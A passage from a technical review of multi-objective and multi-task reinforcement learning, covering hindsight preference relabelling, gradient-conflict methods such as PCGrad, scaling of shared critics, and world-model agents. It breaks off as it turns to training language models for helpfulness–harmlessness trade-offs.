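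To prevent collapse, D3PO adds a diversity loss. For each preference w, it creates a slightly different preference w′ and penalises

L_div = E[(KL(π(· | s, w) ‖ π(· | s, w′)) − β ‖w − w′‖₁)²]

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and the last term is a constant β times the sum of the absolute differences between the weights. The loss is smallest when behaviour changes in proportion to the preference, which isn't always what the user needs. At the mine, B is best for all copper weights between 0.4 and 0.6, and the loss penalises an agent that correctly stays with B across that range. The loss's coefficient therefore has to be small enough for the rewards to outweigh it.

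On a simulated humanoid with two objectives, D3PO reached a hypervolume of 4.03 × 10⁵, compared with 2.08 × 10⁵ for the best of five other methods. Removing either the diversity loss or late weighting left the agent with a single trade-off on this task.

### Reusing data under other preferences

Collapse can also come from the training data. The idea of changing the preference on stored steps came from *Hindsight experience replay*, a method for agents with a single reward. If a robot tries to reach one spot but arrives at another, it can learn from the failure by treating the second spot as its goal. Similarly, the preference on a stored step can be changed from the trade-off the agent was asked for to the one it achieved.

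*Hindsight Preference Replay Improves Preference-Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Shianifar, Schukat and Mason, 2025) keeps each original step in CAPQL's replay buffer and adds copies relabelled with different preferences. Some copies use preferences sampled near the requested one. At the end of the episode, the algorithm adds another copy of each step, whose preference matches the return the agent achieved.

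The agents trained on six simulated robots for 300,000 steps, with five seeds each. Average hypervolume rose on five of the robots, and three of those gains were statistically significant. It fell significantly on the sixth, a running robot called HalfCheetah. On the humanoid, expected utility went from 323 to 1,613.

The size of these gains depends on the baseline. Shianifar and colleagues describe CAPQL as training on each step only under the preference that produced it. But Lu and colleagues, who designed CAPQL, describe it as drawing a new preference at every training step, which would already reuse data across preferences. Part of the gains may therefore come from restoring a feature of the original algorithm.

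Bonin, Strickland and Durand (2026) later found, in *On Preference Coverage Collapse from Hindsight Relabeling in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, that relabelling can seriously harm performance. They tested four algorithms on nine tasks, with 16 seeds in most cases, and relabelled stored steps with the preference that matched the achieved trade-off. Expected utility fell in 19 of the 36 algorithm-task combinations, rose in one and showed no clear change in 16. The largest fall was four times the standard deviation between runs.

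One easily fixed cause of the harm was that the usual conversion from rewards to weights sets negative numbers to zero, so an objective that measures a penalty can never receive any weight. Rescaling each objective using its lowest and highest values removed the harm on one task, a four-legged robot with two objectives. The 19 harmful cases are the ones left after this correction.

Bonin and colleagues attribute the cases where relabelling did harm to a shrinking range of training preferences. In those cases, the agent earned less than 90 per cent of the baseline's utility on an average of 69 per cent of preferences. A hopping robot that falls over within a few dozen steps achieves some accidental mixture of speed and height. If the buffer records that mixture as the requested preference, the critic trains on little else. The critics usually predicted the relabelled steps more accurately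 than the original ones, so noise in the relabelled data doesn't explain the harm.

The two studies' results differ most on a simulated walker. Both used the same base algorithm, but Shianifar and colleagues found that relabelling more than doubled hypervolume, while Bonin and colleagues found that it lowered expected utility by about two standard deviations.

The share of relabelled steps in each design may explain why. Bonin and colleagues varied this share for CAPQL on the two-objective hopper. Performance held up when they relabelled half the steps, slipped at three quarters and collapsed when they relabelled all of them. In Shianifar and colleagues' pseudocode, the buffer stores each original step, one copy with the achieved preference and usually one or more copies with nearby preferences. Achieved preferences then make up at most about a third of the buffer, which is less than the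 half that did no harm on the hopper.

This explanation is plausible but not certain. The test of different shares covers only one algorithm on one task. Also, Bonin and colleagues first say that relabelled steps are added to the originals, but their explanation of the collapse depends on the relabelled steps replacing the originals.

Two other results support the explanation. Bonin and colleagues replaced preferences with uniformly random ones on two tasks and detected no harm, so changing the label is not harmful in itself. They also tried replacing each preference with a mix of 75 per cent the requested preference and 25 per cent the achieved one. This repaired 16 of the 19 harmful cases and cut the share of badly served preferences from 69 to 6 per cent.

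### Preferences the network has not trained on

Preferences vary continuously, so a randomly drawn test preference will almost never exactly match one from training. In this narrow sense, most of the evaluations above use unseen preferences. Yang and colleagues tested a restaurant-booking agent in 5,000 dialogues with random weights on success and brevity, and its success rate rose as the weight on success increased. Lu and colleagues tested their agents on ten random preferences at a time. But these test preferences came from the same range as the training preferences, so the results show that the networks can handle new preferences that fall between similar ones seen in training.

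Yang and colleagues also gave trained agents a new task with a single reward and no stated preference, then searched for the preference weights that produced the most reward. In the fruit tree task, the search put most of the weight on the right nutrient after 15 episodes. In Super Mario Bros., it put the largest weight on the right objective in only three of five variants after 100 episodes. The agents had already trained across the full range of preferences, so this mainly tests whether they can identify a preference, rather than whether they can act on an unfamiliar one.

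Reymond and colleagues explore by repeatedly requesting returns slightly beyond any the agent has achieved. This works in small steps, with new episodes to correct the network after each one.

The coverage collapse gives indirect evidence about larger gaps. Relabelling concentrated the critic's training on a narrow range of preferences, but the evaluation covered the full range. In three of the four severely harmed cases that Bonin and colleagues examined by preference, utility held up near the trade-off the agent had achieved and fell steeply farther from it. A preference input alone did not make those agents competent outside the range on which they had mostly trained.

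## When do tasks compete for shared parameters?

Tasks compete when a change to the shared network improves one and worsens another. This can happen for at least three reasons, which are easy to confuse. The network may be too small to do every task well. The rewards may be on such different scales that one task dominates training. Or the tasks may pull the parameters in opposing directions for a while, even though the network could eventually learn them all.

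### Too few shared features

Hu, Xian and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Scalarization in Multi-Task Learning*, isolate the effect of network size in a linear model. Their k tasks share the same inputs, but each has its own target to predict. A shared layer W turns an input x into q numbers, called features, and a separate head aᵢ for each task combines those features into a prediction:

fᵢ(x) = xᵀ W aᵢ

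Let ŷᵢ be the list of predictions that the best linear model for task i alone would make on the training data. With squared error and the best possible heads, the shared layer adds this much to the loss of task i:

‖ŷᵢ‖² − ‖P ŷᵢ‖²

Here P is the projection onto the span of the shared features. A good shared layer therefore captures as much of every ŷᵢ as it can.

Suppose the tasks are linearly independent, so that no ŷᵢ is a weighted combination of the others. The tasks then compete if the layer has fewer features than there are tasks. If it has at least as many features as tasks, it can capture every target completely. All tasks then reach their optimum together, and the Pareto front is a single point that can be reached with any positive weights.

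In the smallest case, two tasks share one feature, and their targets are perpendicular vectors of length 1. If the feature lies between the targets at an angle θ from the first, it captures a share cos²θ of the first target and sin²θ of the second, which always sum to 1. At 30 degrees the shares are 0.75 and 0.25, and at 45 degrees they are equal. No choice of heads or weights can raise the total, but a second feature would bring both shares to 1.

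The possible results form a straight edge, like the mixtures of copper and zinc at the mine, so unequal weights give the whole feature to one task. Unlike this trade-off, the one at the mine came from the environment, so a larger network could not remove it.

Similar tasks compete less. If the two targets were only 60 degrees apart, a feature halfway between them would capture 0.75 of each.

Hu and colleagues also show that enough width removes the trade-off in a common kind of non-linear network. With n training examples and k tasks, nk hidden units are enough to fit every label for every task. For 1,000 examples and 50 tasks, that is 50,000 units. A smaller network may also be enough. Fitting the training data does not guarantee good predictions on new data.

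### A balanced solution that no weights reach

When three or more tasks share one feature, weighted sums can miss part of the Pareto front. Each head can use the feature with a positive or negative sign, and each pattern of signs produces its own surface of possible results. Reversing every sign gives the same surface, so the eight sign patterns for three tasks produce four surfaces.

Suppose three targets have length 1 and each pair has an inner product of −0.2, so any two are about 102 degrees apart. The table shows how much of each target some possible features capture.

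| Shared feature | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favours tasks 1 and 2 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Favours tasks 1 and 3 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Favours tasks 2 and 3 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Balanced | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.36 |

Three different features produce the balanced result, each with a different head's sign reversed, so three of the surfaces meet there. The result is Pareto optimal because no single feature captures at least 0.36 of every target and more than 0.36 of one. Its weighted score is 0.36 for any weights, but the other three rows average 0.4 on every task. At least one of those rows therefore scores 0.4 or more, so maximizing a weighted sum never selects the balanced result.

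Site B was in the same position when the mine's owner had to stay at one site. Randomness helps here too. A network that picks one of the first three features at random for each prediction captures 0.4 of every target on average. Hu and colleagues propose randomised networks for this reason.

Hu and colleagues' three-task example is meant to show the same thing, but its numbers don't quite show it. With the coordinates they list, the surfaces meet at about 0.22 for each task, while a feature along the first axis captures more for every task (0.96, 0.24 and 0.24). Their general theorem does not depend on the example. It states that, with one feature and some technical assumptions, weighted sums reach the whole front only if the signs of some targets can be reversed so that no pair has a negative inner product. Two tasks always meet this condition. For targets drawn at random from a symmetric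 distribution, the chance of meeting it shrinks exponentially with the square of the number of tasks. They prove a similar result for one feature fewer than there are tasks, but leave the cases in between open.

They also tested the prediction on robot data, using one shared feature to predict three torques from positions, velocities and accelerations. The solutions from 100,000 random weightings clustered near the corners of the front and along parts of its edges. Two algorithms that combine the tasks' gradients in other ways found balanced solutions in the middle.

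These results concern supervised models that receive no preference as an input. A conditioned policy can change its features when the preference changes, so it does not have to settle on one trade-off. A network too small for all the behaviours its preferences require would presumably have to sacrifice some of them, but the theorem does not prove this or establish how large a conditioned policy should be.

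### Gradients that point against each other

Even a network with enough capacity still has to find the common solution. Training moves the parameters in small steps, and each task's gradient gives the direction that would improve that task fastest. *Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning* (Yu, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) defines two gradients as conflicting when their inner product is negative, which means the angle between them is more than 90 degrees.

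Suppose a network has two parameters, x and y, and the losses on its two tasks are 2x² and (x − y)²/2. Both losses are zero at (0, 0), so the tasks have no lasting trade-off. At (−1, −2), the losses are 2 and 0.5, and the directions of fastest improvement are

g₁ = (4, 0) and g₂ = (−1, 1), with g₁ · g₂ = −4

The two tasks' gradients conflict, and their sum is (3, 1). A gradient descent step along this sum, with a learning rate of 0.1, reduces the first task's loss from 2 to 0.98 but raises the second's from 0.5 to 0.72.

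Yu and colleagues' method, PCGrad, removes the part of each gradient that points against the other:

g₁′ = g₁ − (g₁ · g₂ / ‖g₂‖²) g₂ = (4, 0) + 2(−1, 1) = (2, 2)

g₂′ = g₂ − (g₁ · g₂ / ‖g₁‖²) g₁ = (−1, 1) + ¼(4, 0) = (0, 1)

The new sum is (2, 3), and moving a tenth of that distance lowers both losses, to 1.28 and 0.41. PCGrad leaves gradients that do not conflict unchanged. With more than two tasks, it compares each gradient with the others in random order. Gradients from different reward terms within one task can also conflict. *Scalable Multi-Objective Robot Reinforcement Learning through Gradient Conflict Resolution* adapts PCGrad to robots by distinguishing the main objectives from terms that only regularise the behaviour.

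The plain sum would also reach (0, 0) after enough steps of this size, so its harm to the second task is temporary. Yu and colleagues agree that conflict is not harmful by itself, but they expect it to do harm when one gradient is also much longer than the other and the loss curves sharply. The step then helps the dominant task less than its gradient predicts and hurts the other task more.

PCGrad stops training when two gradients point in exactly opposite directions, because the projection reduces both to zero. In the linear model with one feature, this happens at every feature angle θ between the two targets if the heads stay at their best values and training changes only θ. The two shares then change at rates of −sin 2θ and sin 2θ, so PCGrad would leave the feature where it started. No way of combining the gradients can make up for the missing feature. *MCPDisCo* (2026), which applies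 PCGrad to two parts of an agent's reward, adds that the projection does not guarantee steady improvement when steps are finite and gradients are noisy.

The multiple-gradient descent algorithm (MGDA) moves along the shortest weighted average of the task gradients, which improves every task, and stops when no direction improves every task. MGDA found the balanced solutions on the robot data. GradDrop randomly deletes individual entries of the task gradients, and is more likely to delete those whose sign is outweighed by the other tasks.

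### Does altering the gradients help?

Yu and colleagues tested PCGrad on Meta-World, a benchmark in which a simulated robot arm does tasks such as pressing a button. One network trained with PCGrad solved all the tasks in a set of 10 and about 70 per cent in a set of 50. The same learning algorithm without PCGrad solved fewer than half in each set. Agents trained separately on each task eventually matched PCGrad, but needed about 2 million more samples on the smaller set and 15 million more on the larger one.

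Kurin, De Palma and colleagues (2022), in *In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning*, argue that such comparisons use a weak baseline. They trained a network on the plain sum of the task losses but added standard single-task techniques: a larger replay buffer, a penalty on large weights in the actor, and rewards divided by each task's standard deviation.

After two million training steps, none of the methods that alter gradients did significantly better than the sum on either set of tasks. PCGrad's average on the 50 tasks was slightly higher, but because it needs a separate gradient for every task, each run took about nine days, compared with 15 hours for the sum. A related method, IMTL, crashed in every run. Up to half of its task weights were negative, which means it was training the network to do those tasks worse.

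The results were similar in supervised learning. When the networks had to recognise 40 attributes in photographs of faces, all seven methods were between 90.2 and 91.0 per cent accurate, and the plain sum scored 90.9. A version of GradDrop that ignored the signs of the gradients did about as well as the original, so GradDrop probably doesn't work by resolving conflicts.

Kurin and colleagues suggest that these methods act as *regularisers*, reducing overfitting by adding noise or by stopping short of the lowest training loss. They offer this as a partial explanation, based mainly on the face data. For the robot tasks, they suggest that PCGrad helps to even out differences in the scale of returns. They prove that PCGrad's updates are always equivalent to reweighting the tasks. In the two-parameter example, the update (2, 3) equals 1.25g₁ + 3g₂, a weighted sum that favours the task with the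 shorter gradient.

A year later, Hu and colleagues objected to a theoretical argument by Xin and others that weighted sums can reach the whole front, though they did not dispute such experiments. The argument assumes a convex problem, but even a two-layer linear network makes the problem non-convex.

The two positions are compatible. Kurin and colleagues found that on the face data, the unregularised sum quickly drove the training loss of every task towards its minimum, so those networks had enough capacity. Hu and colleagues' theorem is about networks with too little capacity. Kurin and colleagues also judge methods mainly by average performance, and a method can do well on average without being able to reach every balance between the tasks.

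### Scale or direction?

If PCGrad both reweights tasks and changes the direction of the update, either effect could explain its success. Yu and colleagues tried to separate the two by keeping only PCGrad's change to the update's direction or only its change to the update's length. Both versions did worse than full PCGrad, and the length-only version did much worse, which suggests that direction matters. However, Kurin and colleagues believe that Yu and colleagues' baseline did badly because its rewards were not normalised, and unequal rewards also affect the direction of the summed gradient.

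In the two-parameter example, the conflict between gradients did damage only because the losses had unequal scales. Dividing the first loss by 4 shortens g₁ to (1, 0). The angle between the gradients is still 135 degrees, but their sum is now (0, 1), which helps the second task without hurting the first.

Joshi and colleagues ran a newer comparison on the 50 Meta-World tasks, with ten seeds and a billion steps of experience per run. All the methods in the table build on the Proximal Policy Optimization algorithm.

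| Method | Success rate, per cent |
|---|---|
| Plain sum | 63.3 |
| PCGrad | 59.7 |
| CAGrad, which also alters gradients | 67.7 |
| Separate output head for each task | 74.0 |
| FAMO, which adjusts the task weights | 74.5 |
| Plain sum without a critic | 74.5 |

Joshi and colleagues conclude that resolving gradient conflict consistently improves performance, but their results support a narrower conclusion. PCGrad, which targets conflict most directly, did no better than the plain sum, while adjusting the weights added 11 percentage points. They found conflicts in the critic but not in the policy, and note that a shared critic is harder to train because rewards and gradient sizes vary between tasks. These differences in scale are therefore a likely cause of the problem, although removing the critic also removes any errors in its estimates.

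*Uniform Loss vs. Specialized Optimization* (Gama and Grassi, 2025) provides a cleaner test in supervised learning. A network that predicted 11 properties of molecules with equal weights did 135.7 per cent worse, on average, than specialist networks trained on one property each. The best multi-task optimiser cut this to 53.6 per cent. Gama and Grassi then trained a new network with fixed task weights taken from a run of that optimiser, and it did 53.7 per cent worse than the specialists. Almost all of the improvement therefore came from choosing better weights rather than from adjusting them at every step.

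Finding such weights is still difficult. When Gama and Grassi used weights from a run with a different learning rate, results were about 50 to 95 per cent worse than the specialists'. *AutoScale* (2025) describes the effort needed to find good weights as a major open problem for weighted sums, and proposes a way to find them in a single training run.

Even with better weights, the shared network's error was more than 50% higher than the specialists', and the experiment does not show whether limited capacity or conflicting gradients caused the gap. A designer could find out by training the shared network to copy the specialists. If it can copy them all accurately, it has enough capacity, and the problem is in training. Normalising every task's reward then shows how much of the problem comes from differences in reward scale. Enlarging the network is a less informative test, because size affects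 both how much the tasks interfere and what the network can represent.

### Larger networks and rare tasks

Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Why Larger Models Learn More*, study both effects of size. They start with another linear model, in which each task appears with a certain frequency and needs several features of different strengths. They prove that the best shared layer with N features keeps the N with the highest product of task frequency and feature strength.

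Suppose a common task makes up 90 per cent of the data and needs features of strength 1, 0.5 and 0.2, while a rare task makes up the other 10 per cent and needs one feature of strength 1. Multiplying each feature's strength by its task's share of the data gives 0.9, 0.45 and 0.18 for the common task and 0.1 for the rare one. A network with room for only three features uses them all on the common task, however long it trains, so it needs room for a fourth to learn the rare task.

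Wider networks also retain more of what they learn about a rare task. In one experiment, Huang and colleagues withheld the rare task for up to 1,280 steps and then supplied the missing examples in one batch, which kept its overall frequency the same. Narrow networks learned something from each batch but lost it before the next, while wide ones retained enough to improve from one batch to the next. They explain that once a wide network has learned the common tasks well, the gradients from those tasks become too weak to overwrite what it has learned about the rare one.

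They then inserted artificial tasks, such as comparing two symbols according to a hidden order, into the training text of language models with 4 million to 4 billion parameters. Only the larger models learned the rarer tasks. For the comparison task, they measured the cosine between the gradient from ordinary text and the direction that would improve the task. A cosine of zero means the text neither helps nor hurts the task. In a model with 20 million parameters, the cosine averaged 0.10, with a spread of 0.09 between batches. In a model with a billion parameters, it averaged almost exactly zero, with a spread of 0.02. They measured this only on the neurons most involved in the task, and the models were learning to predict text, not to maximise reward.

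*PiKE* (2025) reports that conflict between tasks is rare in large language model training, but *Advancing General-Purpose Reasoning Models with Modular Gradient Surgery* (2026) finds it in reinforcement learning across several domains.

By analogy, a conditioned policy that is too small might perform poorly on preferences it rarely sees in training, though Huang and colleagues did not test this. They suggest that training a model on the target task more often may be more efficient than adding parameters.

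## Does one agent for many tasks match an agent for each task?

On several simulated control benchmarks, one shared agent now does better on average than specialists trained with the same algorithm on one task each, although it still does worse on some tasks. How impressive this is depends on what the experimenters kept equal. If there are 20 tasks and every agent gets a million steps of practice on each task it learns, each specialist learns from a million steps while the shared agent learns from 20 million. The shared agent then has an advantage if anything it learns on one task helps with another. Many studies of multi-task learning train no specialists and only compare shared agents with each other.

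### Wider networks instead of special architectures

Several architectures are designed to limit interference between tasks. Soft Modularization learns how strongly each task should use each part of a network. PaCo builds each task's parameters by combining a shared set in task-specific proportions, and MOORE combines the outputs of several expert networks. These designs are often larger than the networks they replace. In *Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning Enables Parameter Scaling*, McLean, Chatzaroulas and colleagues (2025) asked whether size alone explains their success.

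McLean and colleagues took a plain network with three hidden layers and widened it until it had about as many parameters as each of three special architectures. They trained all of the networks on the 10-task and 50-task versions of Meta-World, with two million steps per task and ten random seeds. The plain network matched or beat all three architectures, and widening it further helped, with diminishing returns. To isolate the effect of architecture, they left out the extra training techniques that come with Soft Modularization and PaCo, so the complete methods might do better. They did not train a separate agent for each task as a comparison.

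Scores from different Meta-World papers are hard to compare because the benchmark's rewards changed without documentation. In *Meta-World+*, McLean, Chatzaroulas and colleagues (2025) ran the same implementation of PaCo on the 10 tasks with both versions of the rewards. It succeeded 73.6 per cent of the time with the newer rewards and 26.2 per cent with the older ones. The newer rewards stay between 0 and 10 on every task, and every multi-task method they tested did better with them. These results fit the earlier evidence that unequal reward scales cause much of the difficulty in multi-task training.

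The critic benefits more than the actor from extra size. With ten tasks and both networks 1,024 units wide, McLean and colleagues found that shrinking the actor to 400 or even 200 units had little effect, but shrinking the critic by the same amount hurt performance substantially. They suggest the critic needs more capacity because it has to estimate the value of actions in every task.

They also counted *dormant* neurons, which are almost inactive whatever the input. A large share of dormant neurons is a sign that a network is losing *plasticity*, its ability to keep learning. Larger networks had more dormant neurons when trained on 10 tasks, but even the largest had almost none when trained on 50. Success on the 10 tasks still rose with network size, so the dormant neurons had not yet visibly hurt performance.

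### A large critic trained on many tasks

*Bigger, Regularized, Categorical* (Nauman, Cygan and colleagues, 2025) compares a shared agent with single-task agents. Its method, BRC, makes three changes to standard actor-critic algorithms.

The first is a much larger critic. Ordinary critics got worse when Nauman and colleagues enlarged them. BRC's critic avoids this with *residual connections*, which add each block's input to its output, and *layer normalisation*, which controls the size of the signals inside the network. The default critic is 4,096 units wide, compared with 256 for the actor.

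The second change is to the critic's loss. Instead of predicting one number, the critic assigns a probability pᵢ to each of 101 evenly spaced returns zᵢ between −10 and 10. Its value estimate is the average, Σ pᵢ zᵢ. Training minimises the cross-entropy

L = −Σ qᵢ log pᵢ

where q is a target distribution calculated from the reward and the critic's prediction for the next step. The gradient of this loss with respect to the network's raw score for return i is pᵢ − qᵢ, which always lies between −1 and 1. With squared error, by contrast, the gradient is proportional to the error. If one task has returns around 1,000 and another has returns around 10, a 10 per cent error on the first produces a gradient 100 times as large. To fit every task into the same range, BRC also divides each task's rewards by roughly the largest return the agent has had on that task.

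The third change is a *task embedding*, a list of 32 numbers for each task that the agent adds to its input and learns along with the rest of the critic. The usual alternative is a separate output head for each task. If f(s, a) is the list of features that the shared layers compute, the two designs estimate the value of an action on task k as

separate heads: Qₖ = aₖ · f(s, a)

task embedding: Qₖ = Q(s, a, eₖ)

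Separate output heads for each task can only weight the same features differently, as in the linear model of shared capacity, while a task embedding lets the features change with the task. On nine humanoid tasks, embeddings beat separate heads at every network size, and separate heads beat single-task agents only when the network was large enough. In a run with 12 robot bodies, tasks with similar bodies ended up with similar embeddings.

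Task embeddings are not always so useful. In *One Model for All Tasks*, Pu, Niu and colleagues (2025) added them to an agent that played eight Atari games and saw little lasting benefit on the harder games. An Atari screen already shows which game is being played, so the embedding may have added little information.

### How BRC compares with specialists

Nauman and colleagues tested BRC on 283 tasks, including robot locomotion, object manipulation and Atari games. Their main baseline was the same algorithm trained separately on each task. Both versions had the same number of steps per task, so the shared agent trained on more data than any single-task agent. It also made fewer updates than the single-task agents combined, one-twentieth as many when there were 20 tasks.

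On average, the shared agent matched or beat the single-task agents on every benchmark. On 20 difficult humanoid tasks, it reached the same performance as the best single-task method with about half as many steps per task and one-fortieth as many updates.

*Scaling Tasks, Not Samples* (Liu, Ye and colleagues, 2026) lists scores for individual humanoid tasks after a million steps. The table averages these scores on a scale where 0 is random behaviour and 1 is the benchmark's threshold for success. EZ-M is the paper's own shared agent, which also learns to predict the robot's movements.

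| Agent | 9 tasks, robot without hands | 14 tasks, robot with hands |
|---|---|---|
| BRC, one agent per task | 0.83 | 0.44 |
| BRC, shared agent | 0.96 | 0.54 |
| EZ-M, shared agent | 0.93 | 0.70 |

The shared version of BRC beat the specialist on 17 of the 23 tasks, but some of its losses were large. For the robot with hands, sharing raised the running score from 45 to 172 but lowered the walking score from 771 to 515.

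The Atari average is even less representative. Across 26 games, the shared agent averaged 0.85 of the human score and the specialists 0.67, but the specialists scored higher in 15 of them. About four-fifths of the difference in averages comes from Boxing, where the shared agent scored 45.1, the specialist −0.1 and the human player 12.1.

### Why sharing helped

Nauman and colleagues tried every combination of the three changes on the nine humanoid tasks without hands. They then divided the total gain among the changes using *Shapley values*, which average how much each change adds over every possible order of introducing them. The larger critic accounted for about 60 per cent of the gain. Adding parameters stopped helping single-task agents at around 64 million, but it still helped the shared agent beyond 250 million.

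Gradients also conflicted less often as the critic grew. Nauman and colleagues suggest that a large enough critic may make methods such as PCGrad unnecessary. But the reduced conflict may not have caused the better performance, since a larger critic can also estimate values more accurately.

In a further experiment, adding three tasks to an agent's training improved its final performance on the original three humanoid tasks, and adding six improved it more. The effect was clearest for the largest networks. Training on more tasks also gave the agent a better start on three new tasks.

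Starting from the shared agent's weights generally made new tasks quicker to learn, and it worked better than giving a fresh agent all the data from the earlier training. In one case, after a simulated hand had learned to manipulate 85 objects, Nauman and colleagues froze the network and used 300 steps of experience to choose the best existing embedding for each of 29 new objects. The hand succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time. However, it could handle most of the new objects with most of the old embeddings, so this was transfer between very similar tasks.

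### Learning the dynamics once

Liu and colleagues argue that agents with a *world model* gain more from sharing. A world model predicts the next state and reward, and the agent uses these predictions to search for good actions. Turning left has the same physical result whatever the task, even though two tasks may call for opposite actions in the same state, so experience from every task can improve the same predictions.

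Suppose an agent needs D steps to learn the dynamics and R steps to learn the reward for one task. Liu and colleagues estimate the total cost of learning K tasks as

with a world model: D + K × R

without one: K × (D + R)

If D is 900,000, R is 100,000 and there are nine tasks, the totals are 1.8 million and 9 million steps.

The second formula assumes that agents without a world model share nothing useful between tasks. This is too pessimistic, because BRC has no world model and its shared version still beat its specialists. The first formula is probably too optimistic. EZ-M did worse without task embeddings, particularly when the networks that predict dynamics and rewards lacked them. If the dynamics were identical in every task, the dynamics network should not need task embeddings. It may need them because stairs and hurdles change what the robot touches.

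EZ-M still did well with only 16 million parameters. It beat the shared version of BRC on 10 of the 14 tasks with hands but only 3 of the 9 without. Its worst result relative to BRC was on the harder of two sitting tasks, where it scored 305 to BRC's 806. Liu and colleagues suspect that contact between parts of the robot's own body is hard to predict. They also found that gradients for walking and running were more similar in EZ-M than in BRC, as their argument implies. All the EZ-M results come from three random seeds.

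Liu and colleagues also compared EZ-M with its single-task version. Average performance on eight tasks rose as the number of tasks trained together went from one to four to nine. They say the total number of environment steps was the same in each case, but don't make clear whether this means steps per task. If it was the total over all tasks, the shared agent did better with much less practice on each task.

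Other results suggest that planning with the world model is not essential. *Representation Learning Enables Scalable Multitask Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Obando-Ceron, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared MR.Q with Newt, a world-model agent introduced alongside a 200-task benchmark in *Learning Massively Multitask World Models for Continuous Control* (Hansen, Su and Wang, 2025). MR.Q learns to predict what happens next but does not use the predictions to plan. The prediction task only shapes the features that the actor and critic receive.

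On all 200 tasks together, MR.Q learned faster at first, scoring 0.11 after two million steps against Newt's 0.08, but the two finished at a similar level. Obando-Ceron and colleagues then trained each agent separately on 28 new tasks, which raised MR.Q's average from 0.13 to 0.62 and Newt's from 0.09 to 0.55.

A simpler agent with neither planning nor the prediction task also matched or beat Newt in all four groups of tasks it was tested on. MR.Q beat this simpler agent in three of the four, so learning to predict seems to help. The study includes no specialists for the 200 tasks, so it doesn't show whether any of these agents matches them.

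### Where larger networks stopped helping

In *Mastering Massive Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning via Mixture-of-Expert Decision Transformer*, Kong, Ma and colleagues (2025) found much less benefit from larger networks. They trained transformers, the type of network behind most language models, to predict the actions in recorded runs of up to 160 control tasks. This learning is *offline*, meaning the agent never acts in the environment during training. Increasing the network beyond about 20 million parameters brought no meaningful improvement. Even with 173 million parameters, the average score out of 100 fell from 88 on 10 tasks to 72 on 160.

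The proposed remedy, M3DT, trains a small transformer on all the tasks and stops when gradient conflict peaks. It then freezes that network, divides the tasks into groups and trains one expert network for each group. Finally, it trains a router that sets each expert's weight. With 174 million parameters, M3DT scored 78 on the 160 tasks. Training the same kind of experts all together from the start gave only 72, no better than the plain transformer. Random groups did almost as well as groups of similar tasks, so most of the gain came from giving each expert fewer tasks.

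In *Towards Scalable Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning with Large Decision Models*, Kulak (2026) trained a transformer called LDM-v0 to imitate specialist agents in about 3,000 environments. It matched the specialists in about 1,000 environments and reached at least 80 per cent of their performance in over 1,600. The specialists were not especially strong, since each used a standard algorithm with no manual tuning for its environment. Training them and recording their data took 12 weeks, compared with six days for LDM-v0.

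LDM-v0's performance improved from 32 to 308 million parameters, then levelled off between 308 and 736 million. Memory limits forced Kulak to train the largest version with batches of 384 examples instead of 1,024, so the smaller batches could explain the plateau.

### Offline training, architecture or diversity?

These studies differ from BRC in several ways at once, so any of those differences could explain why size helped less.

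Offline training probably explains some of it. When Nauman and colleagues trained BRC on 80 tasks both online and offline, the online version did nearly 20 per cent better. An online agent can discover and correct its own mistakes, whereas an agent that learns from recordings may never see the situations its mistakes lead to. The offline version also had an imitation term in its loss, so the gap may not be due to offline training alone. The comparison shows that the offline version scored lower, but not that offline training limits how large a model can usefully be.

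Imitation may cause more interference than learning from reward. In language models, *SFT Conflicts, RL Coexists* (2026) found that imitating examples of one task improved performance on that task by 4.0 per cent on average but reduced performance on others by 5.1 per cent. Reinforcement learning improved performance on the target task by 6.8 per cent and on the others by 2.3 per cent. The models were trained on one task at a time, so the result may not apply to joint training.

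The diversity of the tasks also matters. Kong and colleagues report separate scores for two groups of tasks. In one group, a simulated ant or cheetah must move in different directions or at different speeds. The other contains varied manipulation and control problems. As the total number of tasks rose from 10 to 160, the score of a 173-million-parameter transformer fell from 94 to 90 on the first group and from 84 to 51 on the second. Diversity can't fully explain the drop, because BRC's 80 tasks came from the same two benchmarks as the second group, and BRC still learned faster as it grew to a billion parameters.

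Performance can also plateau because there is little left to learn. *Out-of-Distribution Generalisation with Sequence Models in Offline Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that performance levelled off at much smaller sizes on easier tasks. This explanation doesn't fit Kong and colleagues' varied tasks, where the agent was far from the maximum score.

How tasks share the network also affects performance. M3DT raised the score from 72 to 78 with the same tasks and data. But the effect of a design can depend on how the agent is trained. Pu and colleagues trained a world-model agent online on eight Atari games. It learned simple games such as Pong, but its performance on harder ones such as Seaquest rose and then collapsed as many of its neurons went dormant. Replacing part of the network with a mixture of experts prevented the collapse, even though the experts trained together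 from the start, which had not helped Kong and colleagues.

The Atari collapse also limits what we can conclude from the 50 Meta-World tasks, where task diversity seemed to keep neurons active. Those tasks all use the same robot arm and have similar reward scales, while Atari games differ in their rules and graphics. Adding tasks may protect a network only when the tasks have enough in common.

### From separate tasks to conflicting objectives

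Sharing an agent most clearly helps when the tasks use the same robot body. Nauman and colleagues found that training on such tasks together usually helped, while combining tasks from different robots helped only sometimes. When sharing didn't help, BRC still learned, but slightly more slowly.

By this standard, preferences over several objectives should be good candidates for sharing. A delivery robot has the same body and faces the same physics whether its owner cares more about speed or battery life. A larger critic and balanced reward scales should also help here, for the same reasons.

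But an agent can succeed at many tasks without overcoming a conflict between objectives. The humanoid can walk in one episode and run in the next, and it never had to do both at once in these experiments.

Shared training may also not help every preference. The humanoid with hands ran better but walked worse after shared training. A conditioned policy could likewise get better at driving fast and worse at saving battery. To test this, researchers would have to train specialists for several preferences, give each as many steps as the shared agent gets for that preference, and report the results for each preference separately.

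## How is one language model trained for many trade-offs?

If a user asks which animals they can hunt for fun, a language model might list some, list them with a reminder about licences, or refuse to answer. In *Which Preferences to Train On?*, Lee, Cho and Park (2026) got all three responses from one model by changing the weights on helpfulness and harmlessness. Different weights would suit a hunting magazine and a children's website.

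The state of such an agent is the text so far, and each action adds a *token*, which is a word or part of a word. Rewards usually arrive only when the response is complete. Each objective has its own *reward model*, a separate network that scores responses. Many reward models learn from people's choices between pairs of responses. For a prompt x, a response y and a preference w, training typically maximises the average of

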